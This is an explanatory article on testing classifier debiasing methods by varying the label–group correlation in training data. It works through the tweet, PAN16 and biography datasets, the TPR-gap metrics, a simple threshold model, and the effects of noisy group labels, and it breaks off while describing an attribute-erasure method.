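# Varying the correlation between class labels and demographic groups in training data to test debiasing methods

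## What the experiment varies and what it keeps fixed

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes, such as happy and sad messages. When one demographic group wrote most of the happy examples, the program can learn to treat that group's way of writing as a sign of happiness. It will then misclassify more of that group's sad messages and more of everyone else's happy ones. Debiasing methods are meant to prevent or correct such errors. Researchers test them by building several versions of one training set that differ only in how strongly class and group are correlated. They use each method to train a model on every version, then score all the models on the same test examples.

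The most used case consists of English tweets. Each tweet has a sentiment, happy or sad, and a dialect, African American English (AAE) or Standard American English (SAE). The sentiment comes from an emoji that the researchers have deleted from the text. The dialect comes from a statistical prediction and stands in for the author's ethnicity. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, call this dataset Moji and give the make-up of its 100,000 training tweets:

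| | AAE | SAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Sad | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Half the training tweets are happy and half are in each dialect, but 80% of the happy tweets are in AAE and 80% of the sad ones are in SAE. The test set has 8,000 tweets, a quarter of them in each combination of sentiment and dialect, so dialect doesn't predict sentiment there and a model that relies on it loses accuracy. The experiment tests whether a debiasing method keeps the classifier from relying on dialect, and whether it still does so when the 80/20 split in the training data is changed to 60/40 or reversed to 20/80.

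### The training ratio and the correlation

The target label y is what the classifier should predict, which here is the sentiment. The protected attribute z is the example's demographic group, and it should not affect the prediction. A cell is the set of all examples with the same target label and the same group.

The four percentages inside the table are the joint distribution, P(y, z), and the totals along the edges are the marginal distributions, P(y) and P(z). Dividing a cell by its row total gives a conditional probability. For example, the share of AAE among happy tweets is P(AAE | happy) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. This share is the training ratio, p. In the balanced two-by-two design, P(SAE | sad) is also p, so p determines all four cells: p/2, (1 − p)/2, (1 − p)/2 and p/2.

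It also fixes the correlation between label and group. Code happy and AAE as 1, sad and SAE as 0. Both variables then have mean 1/2 and variance 1/4. The product yz equals 1 only in the happy-AAE cell, so its mean is p/2. The covariance is p/2 − 1/4, and dividing by 1/4 gives

r = 2p − 1.

A ratio of 0.5 means no correlation, 0.8 means a correlation of 0.6, and 0.2 means a correlation of −0.6. A correlation sweep trains the same method at several such ratios.

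The formula holds only when each class and each group makes up half of the data. In another setting, Han and colleagues used training data in which 90% of the tweets were happy. An 80/20 split within each class then produces cells of 72%, 18%, 2% and 8%, and the correlation is about 0.41 instead of the 0.6 given by the formula. The same ratio can therefore produce quite different correlations in two papers if their class balances differ.

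A second reason for keeping the marginals fixed is that classifiers also react to a shortage of one class. Han and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets from 0.2 to 0.8 with no correlation between label and group, and the accuracy of most methods still changed. If the class balance changed along with p, nobody could tell which of the two had affected the scores. A controlled sweep over p therefore keeps the class totals, group totals, number of training examples, model architecture and test set constant. It doesn't relabel any examples, and changes only how many fall into each of the four cells.

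### What counts as a fair result

ŷ denotes the label the model predicts. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out the criteria that most of these experiments draw on.

Demographic parity requires that both groups receive the positive prediction equally often, whatever the truth:

P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1).

Equal opportunity requires this only among the people who really belong to the positive class, for example borrowers who would repay a loan:

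P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0, y = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1, y = 1).

Equalized odds is stricter. It adds the same condition for y = 0, so that wrongful positives are equally common in both groups too.

The sweep experiments mostly measure how far a model falls short of equal opportunity. The true positive rate (TPR) for group z and class y, TPR(z, y) = P(ŷ = y | z, y), is the share of the group's true members of that class that the model classifies correctly. The TPR gap for a class is the difference between the two groups' rates.

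Suppose a test set has 100 tweets in each cell, and a model correctly classifies 90 happy AAE tweets, 60 happy SAE tweets, 70 sad AAE tweets and 80 sad SAE tweets. Its accuracy is 75%. The TPR gap, AAE minus SAE, is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 for the happy class and 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 for the sad class. Researchers combine these into one figure, the RMS gap, by squaring the gaps, averaging the squares over the classes and taking the square root, which gives √((0.09 + 0.01)/2), or about 0.22. The model labels 120 of the 200 AAE tweets happy (90 correctly, 30 wrongly) and 80 of the 200 SAE tweets happy, so the demographic parity difference is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

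In a two-class task, an RMS gap of zero amounts to equalized odds, because a sad tweet that the model misclassifies is also a false positive for happy. The papers still use the term "equal opportunity", treating each class in turn as the positive one.

Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. And when the label is correlated with the group, even a perfect predictor violates parity. In the tweet data, for example, a classifier that made no mistakes on the 80/20 training set would label 80% of AAE tweets and 20% of SAE tweets happy, giving a parity difference of 0.6 and a TPR gap of zero. If it also made no mistakes on the balanced test set, both differences would be zero there.

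Gaps in true positive rate can also make an existing imbalance worse. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) proved in *Bias in Bios* that if a group is a minority in an occupation and has the lower true positive rate there, it makes up a smaller share of the people the classifier correctly identifies than of the occupation itself. For example, if women are 20% of surgeons, and a recruiting tool recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men, women make up just under 16% of the surgeons it finds.

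### Where a debiasing method intervenes

*AI Fairness 360* (2018) sorts debiasing methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing methods change the training data, for example by giving more weight to examples from combinations of class label and demographic group that have few examples. In-processing methods change the training objective, for example by penalising the model for a higher error rate on one group than on another. Post-processing methods change the trained model's predictions or, in a looser use of the term, its internal representation of each text, which is a list of numbers.

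In-processing is the most common kind of debiasing method. Of 341 publications in the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some publications counted more than once. Definitions of these categories vary slightly between papers. Han and colleagues class a method that edits the representation as post-processing, while *AI Fairness 360* uses the term only for methods that treat the trained model as a black box.

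### How the design developed

The first experiments of this type studied robustness to changes in the population rather than fairness. *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2016) includes the task of predicting whether a Twitter user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the nuisance variable. Landeiro and Culotta varied the share of New Yorkers among the men from 10% to 90%, separately in the training and test data. They did this only by choosing which users to include, without changing any labels, and they kept P(y) and P(z) fixed. In one of their datasets, accuracy fell from 85% to 60% as the difference between the training and test correlations grew. Their largest difference was 1.6. This agrees with the formula above, which gives a correlation of 0.8 at a ratio of 0.9 and −0.8 at a ratio of 0.1.

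They said they did not want to equalise predictions across groups, since they expected attributes such as health status to differ by demographics. The same two researchers used the sampling scheme again in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017), adding a task of telling smokers from non-smokers, and extended it to six datasets in *Robust Text Classification Under Confounding Shift* (2018). *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies it to clinical notes, with the source of a note in place of gender.

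The 80/20 split comes from Elazar and Goldberg's *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). Their example was hiring, where a collection of CVs might contain equal numbers of managers and non-managers but too few women among the managers. They knew of no public text data on hiring or credit with the labels they needed, so they simulated the situation with tweets, in one fully balanced version and one 80/20 version. They mainly studied leakage, which is how accurately a separate classifier can recover the group from a model's internal representation. They trained and tested that classifier on balanced data. On 80/20 data, it could have scored well by detecting the sentiment and predicting the group from it.

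*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) increased the number of versions from two to four, testing a new debiasing method at ratios of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Each class and each group had 50,000 tweets at every ratio. The paper also shifted the focus from leakage to the TPR gap, which is the difference in the model's true positive rate between the two groups.

Han and colleagues turned this into a general way to evaluate debiasing methods. They ran eight methods on the tweets at ratios from 0.2 to 0.8, which includes reversed correlations. They stated the rule that the training distribution varies while the test set stays fixed. They also varied the class balance, both alone and together with the correlation. They did the same with online biographies, which have 28 professions as classes instead of two sentiments, by using a single parameter to move from the original distribution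 through a balanced one to a reversed one.

More recent work varies the strength of biases other than label-group correlation. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) injects three different faults into data at increasing strengths to test whether measures for detecting bias respond to the right fault.

### Why a single benchmark is not enough

Many studies still use one level of skew. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), for example, the background of a bird photograph matches the bird's class with probability 0.95 in training and 0.5 in testing. This is a fair test of whether a method helps at 0.95, but it doesn't show how the method's performance changes as the skew varies.

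Results for the unmitigated model, which is trained without debiasing, show what an experiment can miss if it tests only one ratio. Ravfogel and colleagues measured a TPR gap of 0.45 for this model at a ratio of 0.8, and the gap was already 0.19 at 0.5, where label and group are uncorrelated. Rebalancing the cells would therefore have left a good part of the gap in place, but someone who saw only the result at 0.8 would probably attribute all of it to the skewed training data. Han and colleagues even found the unmitigated model fairer at 0.4 than at 0.5, so zero correlation is not necessarily the fairest setting.

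Two methods can perform equally well at 80/20 but differently at 60/40 or 20/80, and people who deploy a classifier rarely know which ratio their data will resemble. Han and colleagues concluded that results on the standard datasets alone do not support general claims about which methods work.

A sweep varies the ratio but keeps the task and the pool of examples the same, which makes it much easier to attribute a change in the gap to the ratio. Data that are naturally skewed to different degrees can also show how the two are related, but less conclusively. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared 28 occupations in their biographies, which became the standard dataset for profession prediction. The TPR gap for women rose with the share of women in the occupation, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on how they represented the text and whether they removed names and pronouns. That is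 good evidence of a link, but occupations differ in much besides gender, and any of these differences could affect the gap. In the training set that Han and colleagues describe, for example, dietitians are 93% women and professors 45%, but there are also about thirty times as many professors, who presumably write about themselves in different words.

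## Working out how a skewed training set produces unequal errors

A model that represents each tweet by a single number is enough to show how a skewed training set produces a TPR gap, and a reader can check the result with a table of the normal distribution.

Suppose each tweet has a score s for how cheerful its wording is. The score is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is +1 among happy tweets and −1 among sad tweets. This holds in both dialects, so neither is harder to classify. The classifier takes the score and the dialect as input and has unlimited training data. Half the tweets are happy, and half are in AAE.

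With these totals, the training ratio p is also the share of happy tweets within AAE, and 1 − p is their share within SAE. The difference between these shares is 2p − 1, the correlation from the previous section. If this correlation changes between training and deployment, *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calls the change a correlation shift.

### How the threshold moves

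The classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution picks the more probable class for every tweet. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an AAE tweet is happy are

P(happy | s, AAE) / P(sad | s, AAE) = e^(2s) × p/(1 − p).

The term e^(2s) is the evidence from the wording. It equals the height of the happy curve at s divided by the height of the sad curve at s, exp(−(s − 1)²/2) / exp(−(s + 1)²/2). The term p/(1 − p) is the ratio of happy to sad tweets among the AAE training examples. For SAE, the ratio is (1 − p)/p.

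The classifier predicts happy when the odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms, this means s > −t for AAE tweets and s > t for SAE tweets, where

t = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)).

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) prove the general version, which doesn't need normal distributions, in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*. They show that the best classifier compares the log of the evidence with the log of the group's own ratio of negative to positive examples.

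At p = 0.8, t is 0.693. The classifier gives a slightly gloomy tweet with s = −0.3 a 69% chance of being happy if it is in AAE, and so labels it happy. If the same tweet is in SAE, the chance is 12% and the label is sad. Tweets with very high or very low scores get the same label in either dialect, so the skew only matters for ambiguous tweets.

Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Happy AAE tweets have a mean score of 1 and are classified correctly when they score above −t, so their true positive rate is Φ(1 + t). Happy SAE tweets must score above t, so their rate is Φ(1 − t). For sad tweets the rates are swapped, with Φ(1 − t) for AAE and Φ(1 + t) for SAE. The gap between the groups is therefore the same size in both classes, and the RMS gap equals that size.

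| Training ratio p | Shift t | TPR, large cells | TPR, small cells | TPR gap | Accuracy, balanced test set | Accuracy, matched test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 0.6 | 0.203 | 0.885 | 0.787 | 0.098 | 0.836 | 0.846 |
| 0.7 | 0.424 | 0.923 | 0.718 | 0.205 | 0.820 | 0.861 |
| 0.8 | 0.693 | 0.955 | 0.621 | 0.334 | 0.788 | 0.888 |
| 0.9 | 1.099 | 0.982 | 0.461 | 0.521 | 0.721 | 0.930 |

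The large cells are happy AAE and sad SAE. Accuracy on the balanced test set is the plain average of the large cells' rate and the small cells' rate. A matched test set has the same correlation as the training set, so its accuracy weights the large cells' rate by p and the small cells' rate by 1 − p.

As p rises, accuracy falls on the balanced test set and rises on the matched one, although the classifier is the same in both columns. A published accuracy that goes up with p therefore doesn't indicate a better model. The classifier is the best possible one for its training distribution, where using the dialect reduces errors. Because the training data are unlimited, the unequal errors don't come from having too few examples in the small cells. Above a ratio of about 0.88, t exceeds 1 and the classifier gets most tweets in the small cells wrong.

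The shift can be undone exactly if the cell sizes are known. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) proves that dividing each cell's predicted probability by that cell's share of the training data gives the classifier with the highest average accuracy over the cells. Here, that division removes the factor p/(1 − p) and returns both thresholds to zero. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) deliberately moves the factor in a similar one-feature model, changing the assumed class frequencies for one group to trace how accuracy trades off against the gap in true positive rates.

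The size of the gap also depends on how hard the task is. If the class means are +d and −d instead of +1 and −1, the threshold moves by t/d and the rates become Φ(d + t/d) and Φ(d − t/d). At p = 0.8, the gap is 0.04 for an easy task with d = 2 and 0.78 for a hard one with d = 0.5. When the wording is a weak indicator of sentiment, the classifier relies more on dialect. Two datasets with the same 80/20 split can therefore produce very different gaps before anyone applies a debiasing method.

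### When the text reveals the group only partly

Real classifiers usually receive only the text and have to infer the dialect from it. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe what happens then with the law of total probability. Writing x for the whole input and z for the group,

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x), summed over the groups.

The prediction is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by each group's probability given the input. If the text identifies the dialect, one weight is close to 1 and the classifier applies that dialect's threshold. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) also concludes that when groups are easy to tell apart, the best model for the whole population behaves like a separate model for each group. If the text hardly reveals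 the dialect, all texts get nearly the same weights, and the opposite shifts for AAE and SAE largely cancel.

The tweet model can show by how much. Replace the visible dialect with a cue that is right with probability a, whatever the sentiment. Among tweets with the cue "AAE", the share of happy ones is no longer p but

q = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p), which gives 2q − 1 = (2a − 1)(2p − 1).

So an unreliable cue weakens the correlation that the classifier can use by the factor 2a − 1, and the threshold moves by only t′ = ½ ln(q/(1 − q)). The gap shrinks a second time because the cue is wrong for some tweets of each group, which then get the other group's threshold. The result is

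gap = (2a − 1) × [Φ(1 + t′) − Φ(1 − t′)].

At p = 0.8 the gap is 0.334 with a perfect cue, 0.225 with one that is right 92% of the time, 0.075 at 75% and zero at 50%. The 92% figure is realistic because Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, recovered the dialect with that accuracy from the output of DeepMoji, a network pretrained on more than a billion tweets to predict emojis. Most of the tweet experiments use DeepMoji to turn each tweet into numbers. At that point DeepMoji had not been trained on any of the skewed data. A yes-or-no cue is still a simplification, because dialect is stronger in some tweets than in others.

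Medical images provide some evidence that a skewed training set produces unequal errors only if the model can recognise the group. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, trained disease classifiers on eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute. They first measured how well a network could predict the attribute from the image, using AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. They then relabelled a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. Where the AUC was below 0.9, this caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy on correctly labelled test data. Above that, the affected group tended to lose more accuracy the easier it was to recognise, and the other group mostly lost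 little.

That experiment used wrong labels rather than resampling, and the difference matters when groups are hard to tell apart. In the analysis by Jones and colleagues, false labels in one group then lower the true positive rate equally for all groups, so the damage does not show up in a fairness metric. In the tweet model, every label is correct and the skews in the two dialects are equal and opposite. Without a cue to dialect, the skews cancel, and both thresholds return to zero with no damage left.

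The measured gaps on the tweets grow at about the pace that the basic model predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the gap was 0.10, 0.19 and 0.26 larger at ratios of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 than at 0.5, while the table gives increases of 0.10, 0.21 and 0.33. This agreement is partly luck, because the real task differs from the modelled one in two ways that have opposite effects on the gap. The real task is harder, as the classifier's accuracy of 0.76 at a ratio of 0.5 shows, which should make the gap grow faster. The dialect cue is also imperfect, which should make it grow more slowly.

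### Why a gap can remain at a ratio of 0.5

The model predicts no gap at a ratio of 0.5, and equal gaps at ratios equally far above and below it, but Ravfogel and colleagues measured a gap of 0.19 at 0.5. A gap also remained when Han and colleagues rebalanced the 80/20 tweets by discarding examples until each sentiment was half AAE and half SAE. The RMS gap fell from 0.39 to 0.13.

In *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT* (2024), balancing men and women in a set of biographies also reduced the bias of two language models without removing it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) report a stronger result for photographs in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. Even when every label occurred equally often with each gender, their models amplified the association between label and gender as much as models trained on unbalanced data.

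Sharma and colleagues give exact conditions under which no gap remains. Their result covers one normally distributed feature, two classes, two groups and a classifier that sees the group. The best classifier satisfies equal opportunity, whatever the relative cost of the two kinds of error, if and only if three things are the same in both groups:

- the distance between the two class means, measured in standard deviations;
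- the ratio of the two classes' standard deviations;
- the ratio of positive to negative examples.

Setting p to 0.5 guarantees only the last of these. The other two depend on the texts and on how the network represents them, and resampling whole cells changes neither. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) uses causal analysis to reach a similar conclusion, that in many cases balancing the data is not the same as removing only the unwanted dependency.

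### Two explanations for a smaller gap at 0.4

The model without debiasing had a smaller gap at 0.4 than at 0.5. Han and colleagues took this as a sign that skewed data are not the only source of bias, but they did not test what the other source was. The tweet model can at least show which possible sources would produce this result.

One possible explanation is that one group is harder to classify. Suppose the class means are ±1 for AAE but only ±0.7 for SAE, perhaps because the features capture sentiment less well in that dialect. At p = 0.5 the true positive rates are 0.841 for AAE and 0.758 for SAE, so SAE's rate is 0.083 lower in both classes. Lowering p raises SAE's rate for happy tweets and reduces it for sad ones. The gap therefore narrows for happy tweets but widens for sad ones, and the RMS gap grows.

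The other possible explanation is that the pretrained features raise one group's scores. For example, DeepMoji might have learned to associate some AAE expressions with happiness regardless of the tweet's content. Happy AAE tweets would then be classified correctly more often than happy SAE tweets, and sad AAE tweets less often than sad SAE tweets. A training ratio above 0.5 has the same effect, so a ratio below 0.5 can cancel it. If training leaves AAE scores too high by b and SAE scores too low by b, the gap is Φ(1 + t + b) − Φ(1 − t − b), which is zero when t = −b. For b = 0.203, the required ratio is 0.4.

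| Training ratio p | RMS gap, SAE harder to classify | RMS gap, AAE scores pushed up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.302 | 0.107 |
| 0.4 | 0.164 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.098 |
| 0.6 | 0.164 | 0.196 |
| 0.7 | 0.302 | 0.302 |

Only the pushed scores give a smaller gap at a ratio of 0.4 than at 0.5. If one group is equally harder to classify in both classes, the gap is smallest at 0.5 but does not disappear. The push is therefore the better of the two explanations, but it has not been confirmed.

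It also assumes that the classifier can't fully correct the push. A classifier that could identify the dialect with certainty could undo the push by moving each group's threshold along with the scores. This is why the conditions of Sharma and colleagues concern the distance between a group's class means, not their position. An imperfect dialect cue would be enough to leave part of the push uncorrected.

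Han, Baldwin and Cohn provide some evidence about the features themselves. They merged DeepMoji's 64 emojis into a happy and a sad class and used its predictions directly, without training on the skewed tweets. The gap between the dialects was 0.005 in one class and 0.180 in the other. If one group were harder to classify by the same amount in both classes, the gaps would be equal with the same sign, whereas a push alone would make them equal with opposite signs. The figures are halfway between these cases, consistent with a disadvantage of about 0.09 in both classes plus a push of about the same size. An opposite skew could cancel the push and reduce the RMS gap from 0.13 to about 0.09, but no further. The evidence is weak because DeepMoji classified only 61% of the tweets correctly. The figures also give only the size of each gap, so they don't show whether the push favours happy AAE tweets,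 as the explanation requires.

Experiments on photographs show more directly that features can carry bias into a new task and that the training ratio can offset it. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pretrained one image network to tell men from women and others on less gendered tasks, then trained each further to recognise eleven attributes such as earrings. The network pretrained on gender had the larger gender difference in false positives for four of the eleven. In another experiment, with a widely used pretrained network, they varied the share of women among the training photographs of people with bags under their eyes. The difference in false positive rate between women and men shrank from −0.46 at a share of 20% to −0.27 at 30% and −0.05 at 40%, so it had almost vanished before the share reached 50%.

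They retrained every layer of their networks, and with enough examples (about 500 for earrings and 4,000 for bags under the eyes), the choice of pretraining no longer mattered. Han and colleagues froze DeepMoji and trained only the layers on top of it, so a bias in its features was more likely to last, even with 100,000 training tweets.

Reporting the signed gap in true positive rate for each class would help distinguish the two explanations. At a ratio of 0.5, a group that is harder to classify in general has the lower rate for both happy and sad tweets, whereas a push toward one label gives the group a higher rate for that label and a lower rate for the other. The RMS gap doesn't show this difference because squaring removes the sign.

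## Choosing a dataset, its labels and its group annotations

A correlation sweep needs a dataset in which every example has both a target label and a group label. Without both, researchers can't sort the training examples into label-group cells or compare the groups' error rates on the test set.

Each cell must also contain enough examples for the largest share of the training set it will make up. In a balanced two-by-two design with a sweep from 0.2 to 0.8, that share is 40%, which each cell reaches at one end of the sweep or the other. A training set of 100,000 tweets therefore requires 40,000 tweets in each cell, or 160,000 in all, unless the researcher uses some of them more than once.

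The task should not already be tied to the group, because resampling can make the groups equally common in each class but can't correct labels that mean something different for each group. Abuse detection is a risky choice for this reason. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets that people had labelled for abuse, then ran them on tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). One classifier classified 17% of the AAE tweets as offensive, but only 6.5% of the SAE tweets. These tweets had no abuse labels, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference in how often they were offensive. In most cases, the gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers compared only tweets containing the same keyword. A sweep on such data would include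 a bias of unknown size at every ratio, including 0.5.

### How researchers built Moji

Elazar and Goldberg chose two tasks they considered unrelated to race, gender and age: predicting a tweet's sentiment and predicting whether it mentioned another user. They could label tweets for both tasks automatically. For sentiment, they listed positive and negative emojis separately and labelled each tweet by the list its emojis came from. They discarded tweets with emojis from both lists and deleted the emojis from the rest.

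The dialect labels come from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), in which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor collected public tweets from 2013 with a US location attached and looked up each tweet's census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. For each user, they averaged the shares of non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic black, Hispanic and Asian residents over the places the user had tweeted from.

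A statistical model then combined these averages with the words of the tweets. It has a separate word distribution for each of the four groups and treats every tweet as a mixture of them. The user's neighbourhood figures set the expected mixture, but the words can outweigh them, so a tweet from a mostly black neighbourhood can still get a low AAE probability if its words are more common elsewhere. The resulting corpus has 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users.

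Elazar and Goldberg kept only annotations from this corpus that gave the author's group a probability above 80%. The standard split in later studies has the 100,000 training and 8,000 test tweets, plus 8,000 development tweets for choosing a model's settings.

### What the Moji labels measure

Dialect is an imperfect stand-in for race. Blodgett and colleagues point out that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American. They call their census figures a "rough proxy" for the likely demographics of the author and the neighbourhood. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, describe the tweets more cautiously as "AAE-like" and "SAE-like". A TPR gap on Moji therefore measures a difference between two ways of writing, and the gap between black and white authors could be different.

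The 80% cut removes doubtful cases, but it probably also favours tweets with distinctive vocabulary and spelling over tweets with the most AAE grammar. Blodgett and colleagues checked their labels against three grammatical features of AAE, such as the "be" in "I be tripping". The features became more common as a tweet's AAE probability rose, peaked between 0.7 and 0.8, and then declined, possibly because the tweets with the highest probabilities are shorter.

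Using a model to label dialect also makes the group unusually easy to detect. The model assigned the labels partly from the words in the tweets, so the words predict the labels by construction. Elazar and Goldberg warned that the data are an "extreme case" in this respect. Their classifiers, trained directly on tweets, recognised dialect 83.9% of the time, compared with 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age in another collection.

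When the tweet model from the previous section uses these figures as the accuracy of the group cue, a training ratio of 0.8 produces a TPR gap of 0.14 for dialect, 0.04 for gender and 0.03 for age. A debiasing method that removes a large gap on Moji might have little to remove from tweets grouped by their authors' gender, even with the same 80/20 split.

The emoji is an imperfect label too. Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment classifier was only 67.4% accurate on balanced data, and they found that many of the tweets it misclassified were ambiguous without the emoji, such as "You make me so angry, yet you make me so happy." Ambiguous text makes the task harder, which widens the gap in the tweet model.

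A more serious problem would arise if speakers of the two dialects used the same emoji to express different feelings. The label "happy" would then mean something different in each group, and rebalancing the cells would not fix that. Elazar and Goldberg noted that the use of some emojis is highly correlated with demographic attributes. This correlation doesn't prove that the emojis differ in meaning, but it is a reason to check a sample of the labels by hand in both dialects.

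### PAN16 and Bios

PAN16 has more direct group labels. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016) describes how annotators looked for public LinkedIn profiles that linked to a personal Twitter account. They took the user's age from a published birth date or, more often, estimated it from the year the user started a degree. They judged gender from the name and photograph and dropped unclear cases. Two people annotated each user independently, and a third settled disagreements.

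This work took so much time that the dataset includes few people. Elazar and Goldberg report 436 users with up to 1,000 tweets each, and they drew 160,000 training tweets from them. The cells are large, but the average user contributed several hundred tweets, so a classifier may learn the habits of particular people instead of those of a gender or age group. Everyone in the sample also has a LinkedIn profile, so the sample isn't representative of Twitter users.

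Bios covers many more people, and its task is closer to a real use, recruitment. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched a public archive of web pages for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and found 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations. The label was the occupation in the first sentence, which the classifier had to predict from the rest of the text. They took each person's gender from the pronouns. They acknowledge that this leaves out people who are neither men nor women, and that they can't be sure the subjects wrote the biographies themselves.

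| | Moji | PAN16 | Bios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Tweets | Tweets | Online biographies |
| Target label | Happy or sad | Mentions another user or not | One of 28 professions |
| Source of target label | Deleted emojis | Deleted user names | Deleted first sentence |
| Group | AAE or SAE | Gender or age | Gender |
| Source of group label | Location and words | LinkedIn profile, checked by hand | Pronouns |
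| Training examples | 100,000 | 160,000 | about 257,000 |

Profession and gender are correlated in Bios even before resampling. In the training set that Han and colleagues describe, the share of women ranges from 9.7% of rappers to 92.9% of dietitians. This makes Bios a realistic test of debiasing, but a difficult dataset for a sweep over correlation strengths. It has only 88 female rappers, so a version in which half the rappers are women can include at most 176 rappers without repeats, and a version with the original proportions reversed can include only 97. When Han and colleagues pushed the distribution far enough toward reversed proportions, the smallest profession-gender group was almost empty and one of the debiasing methods stopped with an error.

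Bios and the Twitter collections also shrink over time, as people delete pages and accounts. Ravfogel and colleagues could retrieve only 393,423 of the biographies. Small differences between papers' results can therefore come from differences in the data they retrieved.

### What wrong group labels do

In 2017, Landeiro and Culotta measured how errors in group labels affect a correction method. Their method gives the classifier the group as an extra input during training. To classify a new text, it averages the classifier's predictions across the possible groups, weighted by how common each group is. This should keep the classifier from using the text as a clue to the group.

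Researchers deliberately mislabeled the group of some training examples and tested the classifier under different shifts in the correlation between class label and group. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. The more F1 varied across these shifts, the less the debiasing method had protected the classifier.

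| Wrong group labels | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of F1 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

With 20% of the labels wrong, the variation more than doubled. One reason is attenuation: random errors in a variable make its measured correlation with anything else smaller than the true one. A method that relies on the measured correlation then corrects too little. Landeiro and Culotta use the formula

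r′ = r × √(1 / (1 + V_e/V_z)),

where r is the true correlation between target label and group, r′ is the measured one, V_e is the variance of the errors in the group labels and V_z is the variance of the true groups. They estimate V_z by subtracting V_e from the variance of the recorded labels.

The formula becomes simpler when the two groups are equally large and each label is wrong with probability e. The recorded labels then have variance 1/4 and the errors have variance e(1 − e). Subtracting gives V_z = (1 − 2e)²/4, and the formula reduces to

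r′ = (1 − 2e) × r.

With 20% of the labels wrong, a true correlation of 0.6 looks like 0.36.

In a sweep, researchers select examples by their recorded groups, so the recorded correlation matches the intended one, but errors in the records make the true correlation smaller. Suppose a fifth of the tweets recorded under each dialect were written by someone from the other ethnic group. A class with 80% AAE tweets then has 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% black authors, and the correlation between sentiment and ethnicity is 0.36 instead of 0.6. Wrong group labels in the test set also mix the two groups. If these errors are unrelated to the classifier's errors, they shrink the measured TPR gap by the same factor, for example from 0.30 to 0.18.

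Landeiro and Culotta tried two remedies on data where a classifier had to guess each user's gender. The simpler one, thresholding, drops every user whose predicted gender has a confidence below some threshold, much like the 80% cut in Moji. In one test, a threshold of 0.9 removed about half of the training examples. The other, correlation matching, estimates the true correlation from the formula and then changes some of the guesses until the data match that estimate. With the best gender classifier (F1 of 0.784), matching reduced the standard deviation of the main classifier's F1 from 0.064 to 0.021, while thresholding reduced it only to 0.061. When the gender guesses were poor (F1 of 0.557), matching raised the standard deviation from 0.072 to 0.124.

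### Why guessing the groups fails on balanced data

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, tried to do without individual group labels. The only group information their algorithm uses is the approximate share of texts in each group. It first assigns the texts to groups at random. It then alternates between finding the directions in the representation that vary most closely with the assignment and reassigning the texts to fit those directions better. Finally, it removes those directions from the representation.

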